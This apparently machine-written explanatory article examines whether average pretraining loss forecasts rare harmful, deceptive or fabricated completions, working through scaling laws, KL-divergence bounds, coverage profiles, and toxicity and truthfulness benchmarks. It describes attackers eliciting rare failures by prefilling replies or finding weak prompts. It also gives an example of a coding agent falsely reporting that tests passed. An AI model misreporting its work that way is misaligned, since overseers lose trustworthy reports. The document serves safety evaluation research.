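# Does average pretraining loss predict how often language models produce rare unsafe completions?

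## What pretraining loss measures and what counts as a rare unsafe completion

A large language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A chatbot writes by drawing one piece at a time from those probabilities. Pretraining loss is the model's average error when predicting text that developers kept out of its training data. Loss falls in a fairly regular way as models grow, so developers can estimate a model's loss before training it. They have no comparably established formula for how often the finished model will explain how to make a poison, mislead its user or invent a court case. The question is whether lower loss comes with fewer such failures in a known proportion, which would let developers forecast the failures from loss.

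### Loss and perplexity

Language models work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokeniser cuts text into them. During pretraining the network runs over a very large body of text, and at each position it gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss at one position is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. Its average over T tokens of held-out text is the cross-entropy:

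L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Loss is measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, the loss on that token is 0.01 nats. At a probability of one in a thousand, it is 6.9 nats.

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, the losses are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30 nats. They add up to 4.61, so the average is 1.15 nats per token. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here about 3.16, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens. Cross-entropy loss is also called "log-perplexity".

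In this calculation, the model only scores fixed held-out text, whereas it generates unsafe completions itself. Any link between the loss and those completions must come from the model's probabilities, which both depend on.

Average losses per token are also comparable only when the tokeniser and the text are the same. If another tokeniser split the same text into six tokens, and another model gave the whole text the same total probability, the average would be 0.77 nats even though that model predicted the text no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, writes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Dividing the total loss by bytes instead of tokens removes that distortion, but the result still depends heavily on the text. For Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable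 weights), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reported 0.337 bits per byte on computer code, 0.667 on web pages and 1.111 on a set of mathematics problems.

### The part of the loss that training can remove

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with a formula that developers still use:

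L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have. It should equal the entropy of natural text, because a sentence can continue in many ways and no amount of training makes the writer's choice certain. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an earlier study of these trends, had already pointed out that they must level off for this reason. Training can reduce the other two terms. A/Nᵃ is the loss added by the network's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the loss added by training on a limited sample for a limited number of steps.

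In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published graph and found that the original fit of the constants was poor, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. The last two columns below show each fit applied to a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens.

| Fit | E | A | a | B | b | Loss (nats) | Removable part |
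|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 | 1.92 | 0.23 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2085.4 | 0.366 | 1.97 | 0.16 |

The two fits give total losses within 3% of each other, but they differ much more in how much of that loss further training could remove. This is because nobody observes E directly, so it has to be estimated along with the other constants. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 nats for E, which is about a fifth of the removable loss. The removable loss is small in any case. With the corrected constants, using ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which takes roughly a hundred times the computation, would lower the loss from 1.97 to 1.89.

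A developer can forecast less far ahead with such a formula than its simplicity suggests. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched four published sets of training runs for alternative curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. At 300 times the largest training run, those curves differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the computation needed to reach a given loss. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) likewise reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in computation widens between the runs used to fit it and the run being predicted. Small models are also hard to extrapolate from because their loss depends heavily on training settings such as the learning rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, saw no scaling law when they tried four combinations of settings at each size,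 and obtained an accurate one only with 256.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats scaling laws as local regularities that hold while the architecture, data mixture, tokeniser and training method stay comparable. Over longer periods, the rate of improvement can change. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Anyone who extended the earlier trend by date would have predicted losses that were much too high, but the break does not refute a formula in N and D, because such a formula does not include dates.

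### Three kinds of unsafe completion

A completion is the text a model produces in response to a prompt. From here on, "unsafe" means harmful, deceptive or fabricated according to a stated test.

A harmful completion, such as working instructions for making a toxic gas, does damage or helps someone do it. A deceptive completion leads the reader towards a belief that conflicts with information the model has, as when a coding agent reports that all tests passed although its own log shows that two failed. A fabricated completion presents invented content as fact, such as a reference to an article that does not exist. The categories overlap, since a fabricated drug dose can also be seriously harmful. Fabrication should still be kept separate from deception, because a model that lacks the correct date can produce a false one without contradicting any information it has.

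A failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test used, because the same model can have different rates under different tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues measured in three ways whether models would give instructions for making dangerous substances. They computed the probability of one specific harmful answer, computed the probability of a telling keyword within that answer, and sampled whole answers to check whether the keyword appeared anywhere. The keyword measure gave higher probabilities than the specific-answer measure, but it assumes an attacker who can write the opening of the model's reply.

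The three kinds of unsafe completion are not equally rare. A well-guarded assistant may refuse almost every request for a nerve agent recipe, but a model with no search tool can often give a confident wrong answer when asked for an obscure person's birthday. Fabrication is often common, and whether it counts as rare depends mostly on which questions people ask.

### One prompt, many prompts

Models usually draw their output at random, so a single prompt can yield a refusal nine hundred and ninety-nine times and a usable recipe once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that one sampled completion of a given prompt shows the behaviour in question the prompt's elicitation probability. If B(o) = 1 marks an output o as unsafe, then for a prompt x:

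p(x) = Pr[B(o) = 1], with o drawn from the model's outputs to x

Many of the tested prompts had small but nonzero elicitation probabilities, under 0.01, even when the model refused them on most attempts.

The unsafe rate is the average of p(x) over a stated distribution of prompts, such as a day's traffic. Very different models can have the same unsafe rate. For example, suppose Model A has an elicitation probability of one in a million on every prompt, while Model B is safe on all but one prompt in ten thousand, where it fails one time in a hundred. Both have an unsafe rate of one in a million. Model A's failures are rare outputs that can follow any prompt, so an attacker would need about a million attempts to get one. Model B's failures come from rare prompts, and anyone who finds such a prompt can expect a failure within about a hundred attempts.

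A failure rate of one in a million produces about a thousand failures over a billion completions. Jones and colleagues say that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. At that failure rate, a test with a thousand completions has about a 99.9% chance of finding no failures.

For some harms a single failure is already too many, and the relevant number is then the chance of at least one. Jones and colleagues call it the aggregate risk. For one completion of each of n prompts it is

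1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ))

Model A's aggregate risk is about 0.1% after a thousand completions, 63% after a million, and nearly 100% after a billion.

### From base model to assistant

Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training. They fine-tune it on examples of good replies, shift it towards replies that people or other models prefer, and use reinforcement learning to reward outputs that score well on some task or rule. Much of what users experience as a model's caution comes from this stage, and pretraining loss does not measure it. Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss describes the raw pretrained model and does not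 depend on the reinforcement learning that teaches it to be helpful, honest and harmless. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss on OpenAI's published curve, despite being almost three years apart. A change of tokeniser between them may have made the comparison less reliable.

### The inference in five premises

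The step from "this model will have a lower loss" to "this model will produce fewer rare unsafe completions" needs all of the following.

1. Lower loss means that the model is closer, on average, to real text. With the text and tokeniser fixed, this is a matter of arithmetic: loss is the entropy of the text plus the model's average shortfall, which statisticians call the KL divergence.
2. A model that is closer on average is also closer in the tail, meaning both its probabilities for rare outputs and its behaviour on rare prompts.
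3. Real text seldom continues the relevant prompts unsafely. A perfect imitation of human writing would be only as safe as the writing.
4. Behaviour changes smoothly with loss, so that a trend across existing models extends to the next one. Emergent abilities, which stay near chance in weaker models and then rise sharply, would break the trend.
5. Post-training preserves the ordering. If one base model produces fewer unsafe completions than another, the assistant built from it does too.

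If people seldom continue a prompt unsafely, and the base model matches what people write there, then the model will seldom fail on that prompt. The smoothness premise extends this conclusion to models that nobody has trained yet, and the stable-ordering premise extends it to the assistant that people use. Loss and unsafe rate could still be correlated if one of these premises were false, perhaps because the developers with the lowest losses also spend the most on safety. That correlation would be a poor basis for a forecast, since it could vanish as soon as a developer changed how it trains its models.

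A developer would want average pretraining loss to predict the rate of rare unsafe completions because loss is much easier to measure. Measuring loss takes one pass over a fixed text and needs no judge, the classifier that labels completions safe or unsafe. Measuring a rate of one in a million by direct sampling takes many millions of completions and a judge that almost never errs. Research on capabilities also gives some reason to ask whether loss predicts safety. Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if their pretraining data are the same, even when nobody could have predicted those capabilities in advance.

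Loss has also entered the debate on safety standards. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared standards. In the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, and expects today's main methods for auditing alignment to become less reliable there. Developers would commit to stopping at agreed limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had caught up. Under this proposal, low loss is a reason for more caution because it indicates a more capable model. The proposal does not depend on low-loss models failing less often.

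## How much an average loss can say about a rare event

Mathematics can settle much of the first two premises. The first, that lower loss means a model is closer to real text on average, is true if closeness is measured by KL divergence. The second, that a model closer on average is also closer in the tail, is false as a general rule. An average guarantees a low rate for a rare event only when the excess loss is already about as small as that rate, and the excess loss fitted for real models is tens of millions of times too large for that.

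### From loss to KL divergence

Write p for the distribution of real text and q for the model's distribution, so that p(y) is how often a text y really follows a given prompt and q(y) is how often the model would generate it. The KL divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) )

where the sum runs over every possible text. Suppose people answer some question "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, while the model gives the two answers 60% and 40%. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09 nats. The entropy of the real answers is 0.50 nats, and the model's loss on them is 0.59. The difference between those two figures is the same 0.09, since cross-entropy always equals entropy plus KL divergence, an identity that *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) sets out among its basic definitions.

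If one model's loss is 0.05 nats lower than another's on the same text with the same tokeniser, its divergence from real text is also 0.05 nats lower, which is all the first premise requires.

Nobody can estimate the divergence itself in general, because it depends on the unknown true probabilities, as *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out. With the corrected constants, the scaling-law fits give an indirect estimate of about 0.16 nats per token for a model of Chinchilla's size.

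For safety, the natural unit is the whole response, and the excess loss adds up over its length. Over 500 tokens, an excess of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats, and an excess of 0.16 adds up to 80. Each term in this sum is calculated with only real text before the current token. Once a model has generated an opening that no person would write, we can't infer from its loss on real text how it will continue.

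### The bound on a single event

Let A be the set of unsafe responses to a prompt. Then p(A) is the share of real continuations that are unsafe, and q(A) is the model's elicitation probability. To connect them to the divergence, replace every response by a label, "unsafe" or "safe", and discard the rest. Discarding information can only make two distributions harder to tell apart. Statisticians call this the data-processing inequality, and Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, use exactly this reduction to two outcomes. It gives

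kl(p(A)‖q(A)) ≤ KL(p‖q)

where kl is the divergence between two yes-or-no distributions:

kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

Now take the case most favourable to the inference from loss to safety, in which real text never continues the prompt unsafely. With p(A) = 0 the first term vanishes and the second becomes −ln(1 − q(A)). That quantity cannot exceed the total divergence, so

q(A) ≤ 1 − exp(−KL)

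The table applies this to responses of 500 tokens.

| Excess loss per token (nats) | Excess per response (nats) | Highest unsafe probability the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 80 | almost exactly 100% |
| 0.01 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 0.000002 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 0.000000002 | 0.000001 | one in a million |

When the excess is small, the limit is nearly equal to the excess per response. To guarantee a rate of at most one in a million, a developer would therefore need an excess of about a millionth of a nat per response, or two billionths per token. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, that would require more than 10²² times the parameters and 10²² times the data. The formula can't be trusted that far out, so these figures give only a rough idea of the scale. The developer also could not confirm that the excess was this small, because the standard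 error on E, the fitted entropy of text, is 0.03 nats, about fifteen million times the required excess per token.

Real text sometimes contains the unsafe event. A related result, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, also covers that case. It limits how much an event's probability under the model can differ from its probability in real text. *On f-Divergences* (2018) evaluates the limit at 4 nats and gets 1.982, on a scale where 2 means that the distributions do not overlap. For a 500-token response, 4 nats is an excess loss of 0.008 nats per token, so at that excess the inequality allows almost any difference between the two probabilities.

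### A model that reaches the bound

In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) describe an image model that comes near the 99.3% limit, using an argument they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. The model is a mixture that draws each image from a very good model with probability 1% and from a model that produces only noise with probability 99%. It gives every real image at least a hundredth of the probability that the good model gives it, so its loss is higher by at most ln 100, about 4.61 nats per image. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the losses of different models can differ by thousands of nats, so the mixture would score about as well as the good model even though 99% of its images would be noise.

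The same arithmetic applies to text. Spread over 500 tokens, 4.61 nats is 0.009 nats per token. At Chinchilla's size, a hundredfold increase in computation lowers the loss by about nine times that amount. A developer could therefore train a model that has clearly lower loss than its predecessor but nearly always produces rubbish.

Theis and colleagues also show that a model can produce excellent samples despite having a very poor loss on new images. Their example is a lookup table that stores real images and reproduces them with imperceptible changes. If the table supplies 99% of a mixture and an ordinary model the rest, nearly every sample looks real, and the loss is again at most 4.61 nats higher than the ordinary model's. The safety counterpart of the lookup table is a program that answers everything with the same polite refusal, which predicts human writing very poorly but never produces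 an unsafe completion.

The mixture that matters for rare failures is much milder. Suppose a model matches real text perfectly, except that once per million responses it switches to harmful text of a kind people never write. Its loss rises by −ln(1 − 0.000001), or about a millionth of a nat per response. For a 500-token response, that is about two billionths of a nat per token. The increase is even smaller if the harmful text overlaps with what people do write.

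Pretraining does not deliberately build mixtures like these, so they may be weak evidence about trained networks. Theis and colleagues note that their bad mixture could still work well in applications. Given part of a real image, it fills in the rest almost exactly as the good model would, because the noise component is very unlikely to have produced the part it was given. In a language model, all the extra loss would likewise come from the opening words of a response, and after a few words of ordinary text the mixture would continue normally. The examples rule out a guarantee based on loss alone, but only experiments can show whether training tends to produce models that behave this way.

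### Overrating and underrating a rare event

Unsafe continuations are usually rare in real text, but not absent. Suppose that people continue a certain prompt unsafely one time in 10,000. A model that puts the rate ten times too low, at one in 100,000, has an excess loss of about 0.00014 nats per response. If it instead puts the rate ten times too high, at one in 1,000, the excess is about 0.00067 nats, nearly five times as large. Both are tiny compared with the 5 nats in the earlier example.

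This is compatible with the usual description of KL divergence, which compares errors on different events. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that the divergence grows without limit when a model gives almost no probability to something common, and grows much less when a model gives some probability to things that hardly ever happen. If a model gives a probability of 0.001 to something that happens half the time, the divergence is 2.8 nats. If it gives 0.001 to something that never happens, the divergence is 0.001 nats. The formula has no term for a text with p(y) = 0, so giving probability to such a text increases the divergence only by leaving less probability for real text.

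For a single rare event, the effect on the loss also depends on the relative size of the error. Raising the event's probability from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 takes 0.0009 away from everything else, while lowering it to one in 100,000 frees up only 0.00009. Overestimating the event therefore raises the loss more than underestimating it by the same factor. Training does discourage overestimates to some extent, but only in proportion to the probability involved. An error of one part in a million changes the loss by about one part in a million.

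A lower loss can also come with a higher unsafe rate. In the example, suppose the model that underestimates the event's probability improves until it matches real text exactly. Its loss falls by 0.00014 nats per response, and its unsafe rate on this prompt rises tenfold, from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. Whether better prediction makes a model safer depends on whether it started above or below the true rate, and on how safe the true rate is.

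### Failures on rare prompts

The discussion so far has covered rare outputs to a single prompt. The second premise also requires good behaviour on rare prompts, and an average is even weaker evidence about those. Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove that the event bound extends to averages over prompts. The divergence between the average real rate and the average model rate is at most the average divergence, even when the event is defined differently for each prompt. This is useful for bounding the overall unsafe rate, but it gives a much weaker guarantee for any particular group of prompts.

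If a group makes up a share w of the text, the whole excess could be concentrated there, and the divergence within the group could be as large as KL/w. Suppose a model has an average excess of 0.0001 nats per response, far lower than the fitted values for real models, and dangerous requests make up one prompt in 100,000. The excess on those requests could be 10 nats, and the bound would then allow an unsafe response to them 99.995% of the time. If a kind of prompt never occurs in the held-out text, its weight is zero and the loss does not restrict the model's replies to it.

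Average loss can barely distinguish the two imaginary models from the previous section, although Model B is far easier to attack. They had the same unsafe rate, but Model A's failures were spread evenly over all prompts and Model B's were concentrated on a few. If people never write the unsafe text and the models are otherwise perfect, Model A's excess loss is 1.000 millionths of a nat per response and Model B's is 1.005 millionths, a difference of five billionths of a nat.

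Other summaries of ordinary inputs have the same limitation. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, study forecasts made from risk scores, which measure how close a model comes to failing on each input. They observe that if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecaster can predict the rare scores from common inputs alone. Average loss provides even less detail because it replaces the separate scores for each input with a single number.

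### The coverage profile

KL divergence is the average of ln(p(y)/q(y)) over real text. An obvious improvement is to look at how that ratio is distributed. Chen and colleagues do so with what they call the coverage profile. For a number N, it is the share of real responses to which the model gives less than about 1/N of their true probability:

Cov_N = Pr[ p(y)/q(y) ≥ N ], with y drawn from real text

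At N = 1,000, for instance, the profile is the proportion of real responses that are at least a thousand times rarer in the model's output than in reality. The measure was introduced to explain why some pretrained models benefit more than others from later training and repeated sampling. In best-of-N sampling, a system draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If the model gives a good answer a thousandth of the probability it should have, a few draws are unlikely to include it, but several thousand may.

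A low divergence does imply good coverage, up to a point. Chen and colleagues prove that, for N of at least e (about 2.72),

Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e)

The logarithm makes this limit weak. With a divergence of 5 nats per response, the model could underrate up to 85% of real responses by a factor of a thousand, and up to 39% by a factor of a million. The paper also shows that no general formula can do much better. In its example, the model gives probability P/N to an event whose true probability is P. The share of real outcomes that the model underrates by a factor of N is exactly P, and the divergence is at most P × (ln N − 1/2 + 1/(2N)), which nearly meets the bound. The limit is even weaker for responses of ordinary length, because the divergence of a whole response generally grows with its length.

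The bound can also be far too pessimistic, as a second example in the paper shows. Suppose a model estimates the probability of a rare event by counting how often it occurs in the training data. If the true probability is one in 10,000 and the data contain 5,000 examples, there is a 61% chance that the event never appears. The model then gives it a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite because the event does sometimes happen. The coverage profile is only 0.0001, however, because the model badly underestimates only that one-in-10,000 event. The infinite average comes entirely from missing mass, the probability of outcomes absent from the training data. If the rare event is an unsafe response, the model never produces it, despite having infinite loss.

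Chen and colleagues argue that this good coverage results from next-token training. Suppose a model gives a noticeable share of real text less than 1/N of its true probability. Each such text in the training data adds at least ln N to the gap between that model and the true distribution. With enough data, the gap becomes visible in the training loss, and training moves to a better model. Their theorem makes this precise, assuming that some available setting of the model matches the true distribution, and shows that coverage can improve faster than KL divergence. This supports next-token prediction, because it means that training on the average loss also teaches the model to cover much of the tail of real text.

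### An experiment where the average improved and coverage worsened

Training can still lower average loss while making rare cases worse. To show how, Chen and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to find paths through graphs. Each prompt listed the connections between numbered points, then gave a start and a destination. Eight layers of four points each separated the start from the destination. Six of the layers had one point that led onward and the other two had two, so every graph had four valid paths. The training data gave one of these paths for each graph, chosen by a rule about odd and even numbers. In 90% of the graphs, the rule picked points whose parity matched that of the layer's position in the sequence, and in the other 10% it did the opposite.

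In principle, the model could identify the rule that applied by checking the parity of a fixed half of the points. The researchers had made this too hard to learn at that stage of training, so the model had to spread its probability over rules it could not tell apart. It trained on a broader set of graphs before the 90/10 mixture. During training on the mixture, the KL divergence kept falling, but the coverage profile improved only until midway through and then worsened, as the model fitted the common type of graph better at the expense of the rare one.

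A simplified calculation shows why both can happen at once. A model that gives each rule a probability of 50% has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and underrates every correct path by a factor of two. If it then learns the proportions and gives the rules 90% and 10%, the divergence falls to 0.33 nats. But on the rare graphs, the correct path now has a tenth of the probability it should have, so the share of real text that the model underrates at least fivefold rises from zero to 10%.

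The researchers then measured how often at least one of N sampled paths was correct. Divergence and coverage predicted this about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N. Picking the saved version of the model with the lowest divergence worked less well than running a tournament designed to find the version with the best coverage. In another experiment, with graphs of 8, 16 and 24 intermediate layers, the final divergence grew in proportion to path length while the coverage profile hardly changed. A model may therefore have a high divergence per response because it could not learn a small part of the data, even though it covers the rest well.

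The models were small, the task was artificial, and the second type of graph made up a tenth of the data, which is hardly rare by the standards of safety testing. Still, the results are good evidence that the average and the tail can move in opposite directions during ordinary training, without anyone building a mixture by hand.

Coverage, however, only measures whether the model gives real text too little probability, and an unsafe output may be text to which it gives too much. Suppose a model matches the true distribution half the time and produces harmful text the rest of the time. Every real response has half its true probability, so the coverage profile is zero for every N above 2, even though half the model's output is harmful. Coverage was meant for best-of-N sampling, where this is reasonable because one good response in N is enough, but safety can require that none of the N is bad.

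### A language whose true probabilities are known

Researchers need the true probabilities of texts to see which ones a trained model overrates, and nobody has them for English. Theory gives some idea of what to expect. Theis and colleagues fitted a single bell curve to data from several separate clusters. The curve with the lowest KL divergence stretched across all the clusters, so it gave a lot of probability to the empty space between them. A model too simple for its data lowers its average loss by spreading out, because giving too little probability to real data raises the loss much more than giving some to things that never occur.

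LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, tested whether language models do something similar. They trained a GPT-2-type network on 1.5 million sentences from the web and then treated it as if it were the language. Its sentences were not always good English, but the researchers could calculate the exact probability of each one. They generated a million sequences from it and trained new models on them, some of the same type and some LSTMs, an older design. They then compared each new model's probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 fresh sequences.

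The new models assigned too little probability to most of the fresh sequences. This is expected, because KL divergence is the average amount of this underestimation on real text and is above zero for any imperfect model. More informatively, the error grew as sequences became rarer. Rare sequences are often long, and small errors on each token add up over a long sequence, but the errors on long sequences were larger than this accumulation would explain.

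When LeBrun and colleagues increased the training set to 30 million sequences, the medium-sized model's perplexity fell from 25.4 to 21.6. The underestimation of sequence probabilities also shrank at first, but then levelled off across most of the range, and the rarest sequences remained the worst estimated. Models trained on ordinary text before learning the artificial language showed the same pattern.

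Probabilities must add up to one, so the model had to overrate some other sequences. The researchers damaged the fresh sequences step by step, with up to 30 random swaps, deletions, insertions and substitutions of tokens. After a few changes the model's estimates were about right, and after more it gave the damaged sequences too much probability. It also overrated strings of randomly chosen tokens, but not the common sequences. The model's tail therefore held too few of the unusual sentences that the language produced, and too much broken text.

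The experiment has limits as evidence about safety. The models are small and old. The artificial language came from a network of the same family as most of the models that learned it, which LeBrun and colleagues expected to make it easier to learn than real language. A model can also give a random string far more than its true probability and still almost never generate it, because the true probability may be smaller than 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The researchers scored damaged text but did not count how often the models wrote any. Damaged text also differs from harmful text, which is usually fluent.

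A later test on graphs found a similar weakness for rare items. *When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) examined models that generate graphs written as sequences, and compared how often patterns occurred in the training data and in the output. On MUTAG, a set of small molecules, the correlation between the two frequency rankings was 0.91 for common patterns and 0.42 for rare ones. In every combination of dataset and notation in the main runs, some rare patterns never appeared in the output.

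## Whether better prediction means less toxic and less false text

A model that predicted text perfectly would have the lowest possible loss, and its probabilities would match what people write even for the rarest continuations. If people followed a certain opening with abuse one time in fifty, the model would too. It would repeat popular myths as often as people do, and it would finish a half-written recipe for a poison as often as people would. The first two premises would hold fully for this model, but it would be safe only if the third also held, that is, if real text seldom continued the relevant prompts unsafely.

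As a model's loss falls, its unsafe rate in each context moves up or down towards the rate in the data for that context. Suppose that 1% of openings are hostile and half of those lead to toxic text, while only 0.5% of other openings do. About 1% of all continuations are then toxic. A model that has learned only this overall rate writes toxic text 1% of the time after any opening. Once it learns to use the opening, its loss falls by about 0.018 nats per response. Its toxicity averaged over all openings stays at about 1%, but its toxicity after hostile openings rises from 1% to 50%. On a benchmark where half the prompts are hostile, its toxicity would rise from 1% to about 25%.

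### Toxicity as models grew

Much of the evidence on this premise concerns toxicity, because a classifier can score it automatically. The usual classifier, Perspective API, scores each text from 0 to 1 and defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion.

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took 100,000 sentences from the web, in equal numbers from four bands of toxicity. They split each sentence in half and gave the first half to five models as a prompt. Each model generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. The main measure, expected maximum toxicity, is the highest toxicity score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts.

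On non-toxic prompts, the expected maximum toxicity was 0.58 for GPT-1, 0.51 for the small version of GPT-2 and 0.52 for GPT-3. Model size explains little of this pattern, since GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as either of the others. Differences in training data may explain more of it. GPT-1 was trained on a collection of books that contained a lot of toxic text, while OpenAI designed GPT-3's data to resemble GPT-2's.

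The fifth model was CTRL, which has 1.6 billion parameters, run with a control token for Wikipedia-style text, although the paper at one point describes it as trained only on Wikipedia. With no other prompt, this version was clearly less toxic than the other models. Adding half a sentence of web text, about a dozen words, removed most of the difference. On non-toxic prompts, it scored 0.49, against 0.52 for the same model with a token for general web text.

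GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the non-toxic prompts. That implies an average rate of at least 2.6% per continuation, so the failures in these tests are thousands of times more common than one in a million.

In the same study, Gehman and colleagues also changed the data while keeping the network, by training GPT-2 further on about 150,000 documents. The share of non-toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 48% to 23% after further training on non-toxic documents, and rose to 77% after further training on toxic ones.

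DeepMind's Gopher family of models, from 2021, ranges from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, so toxicity can be compared across sizes. Without a prompt, the models' toxicity was low, slightly below that of the training text, and did not rise with size. With prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, larger models matched the tone of the prompt more closely. Their continuations of toxic prompts became more toxic with size, until the effect levelled off near 7 billion parameters. This matches the example above, where better prediction moves toxicity to the contexts in which people write it.

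When the researchers put a description of a respectful, polite assistant before the conversation, toxicity no longer rose with model size. It fell slightly in most cases, though not for the most toxic prompts.

Hoffmann and colleagues compared Gopher with Chinchilla, which has a lower loss, and concluded that toxicity in unprompted text is largely independent of loss. They had only those two comparable training runs at large scale.

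Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that toxicity rose smoothly and significantly with model size, even as loss fell. They sampled 25 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, half of them toxic, scored the responses with a different classifier, and used a regression to separate the effect of model size from that of prompt toxicity. They cautioned that it is unclear how large the increase would seem to a human reader.

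*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar et al., 2024) tested 62 models in 17 languages. Its prompts were half-documents averaging about 400 tokens, compared with about 12 in the earlier benchmark. Across base models of all kinds, size had almost no correlation with toxicity (r = 0.015). Within Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data, average toxicity on English prompts rose with size and levelled off near 2.8 billion parameters. Models above 1 billion parameters were more toxic than the 70-million-parameter model by at least 0.3 standard deviations, while the 2.8- and 12-billion-parameter models differed by 0.1 or less. Loss normally keeps falling over that range, so toxicity did not track loss even within one family.

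### Why the toxicity results differ

Most of the disagreement comes from the prompts. Unprompted text measures the overall rate of toxicity, which a small model can already match. Toxic prompts measure how well a model has learned that hostile text tends to stay hostile. Ganguli and colleagues gave toxic prompts half the total weight, although they make up only about a fifth of RealToxicityPrompts, which made an increase in toxicity easier to find.

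Comparisons between model families also mix the effects of size and training data. *OPT* (2022) reports that OPT-175B was more toxic than the GPT-3 model of the same size, and suggests that unmoderated social media posts in OPT-175B's training data were the cause. Differences in training data can hide a trend that is visible within a single family.

The sampling method also affects how often models produce rare outputs. Gehman and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. A slur with a probability of one in a thousand may then never appear. Jain and colleagues used a low temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. Under either method, even a perfect predictor would write differently from people.

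The third premise depends on how often people continue the same openings with toxic text, but none of the prompted tests measured this. People wrote the second halves of the sentences in RealToxicityPrompts, but these are a biased sample because the sentences were selected by toxicity. Gehman and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between the toxicity of the two halves. The selection probably contributes to this, since a sentence from the most toxic band with a mild first half must have a toxic second half.

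The classifiers add further error. Perspective's scores correlated at 0.83 with the researchers' judgments of web documents, but only at 0.65 with their judgments of GPT-2's output. Perspective also tends to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities.

These figures describe older base models. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) found relatively low toxicity in most of the models it tested. But low toxicity in a post-trained assistant is poor evidence about its base model.

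### Falsehoods that people also write

An imitative falsehood is a false answer that a model gives because people often write it. The training data contains plenty of text on the subject, but much of it is wrong. This differs from an invented fact about an obscure subject, which a model gives because its training data contains too little text on that subject.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests language models on 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17% less truthful than a related model with 125 million.

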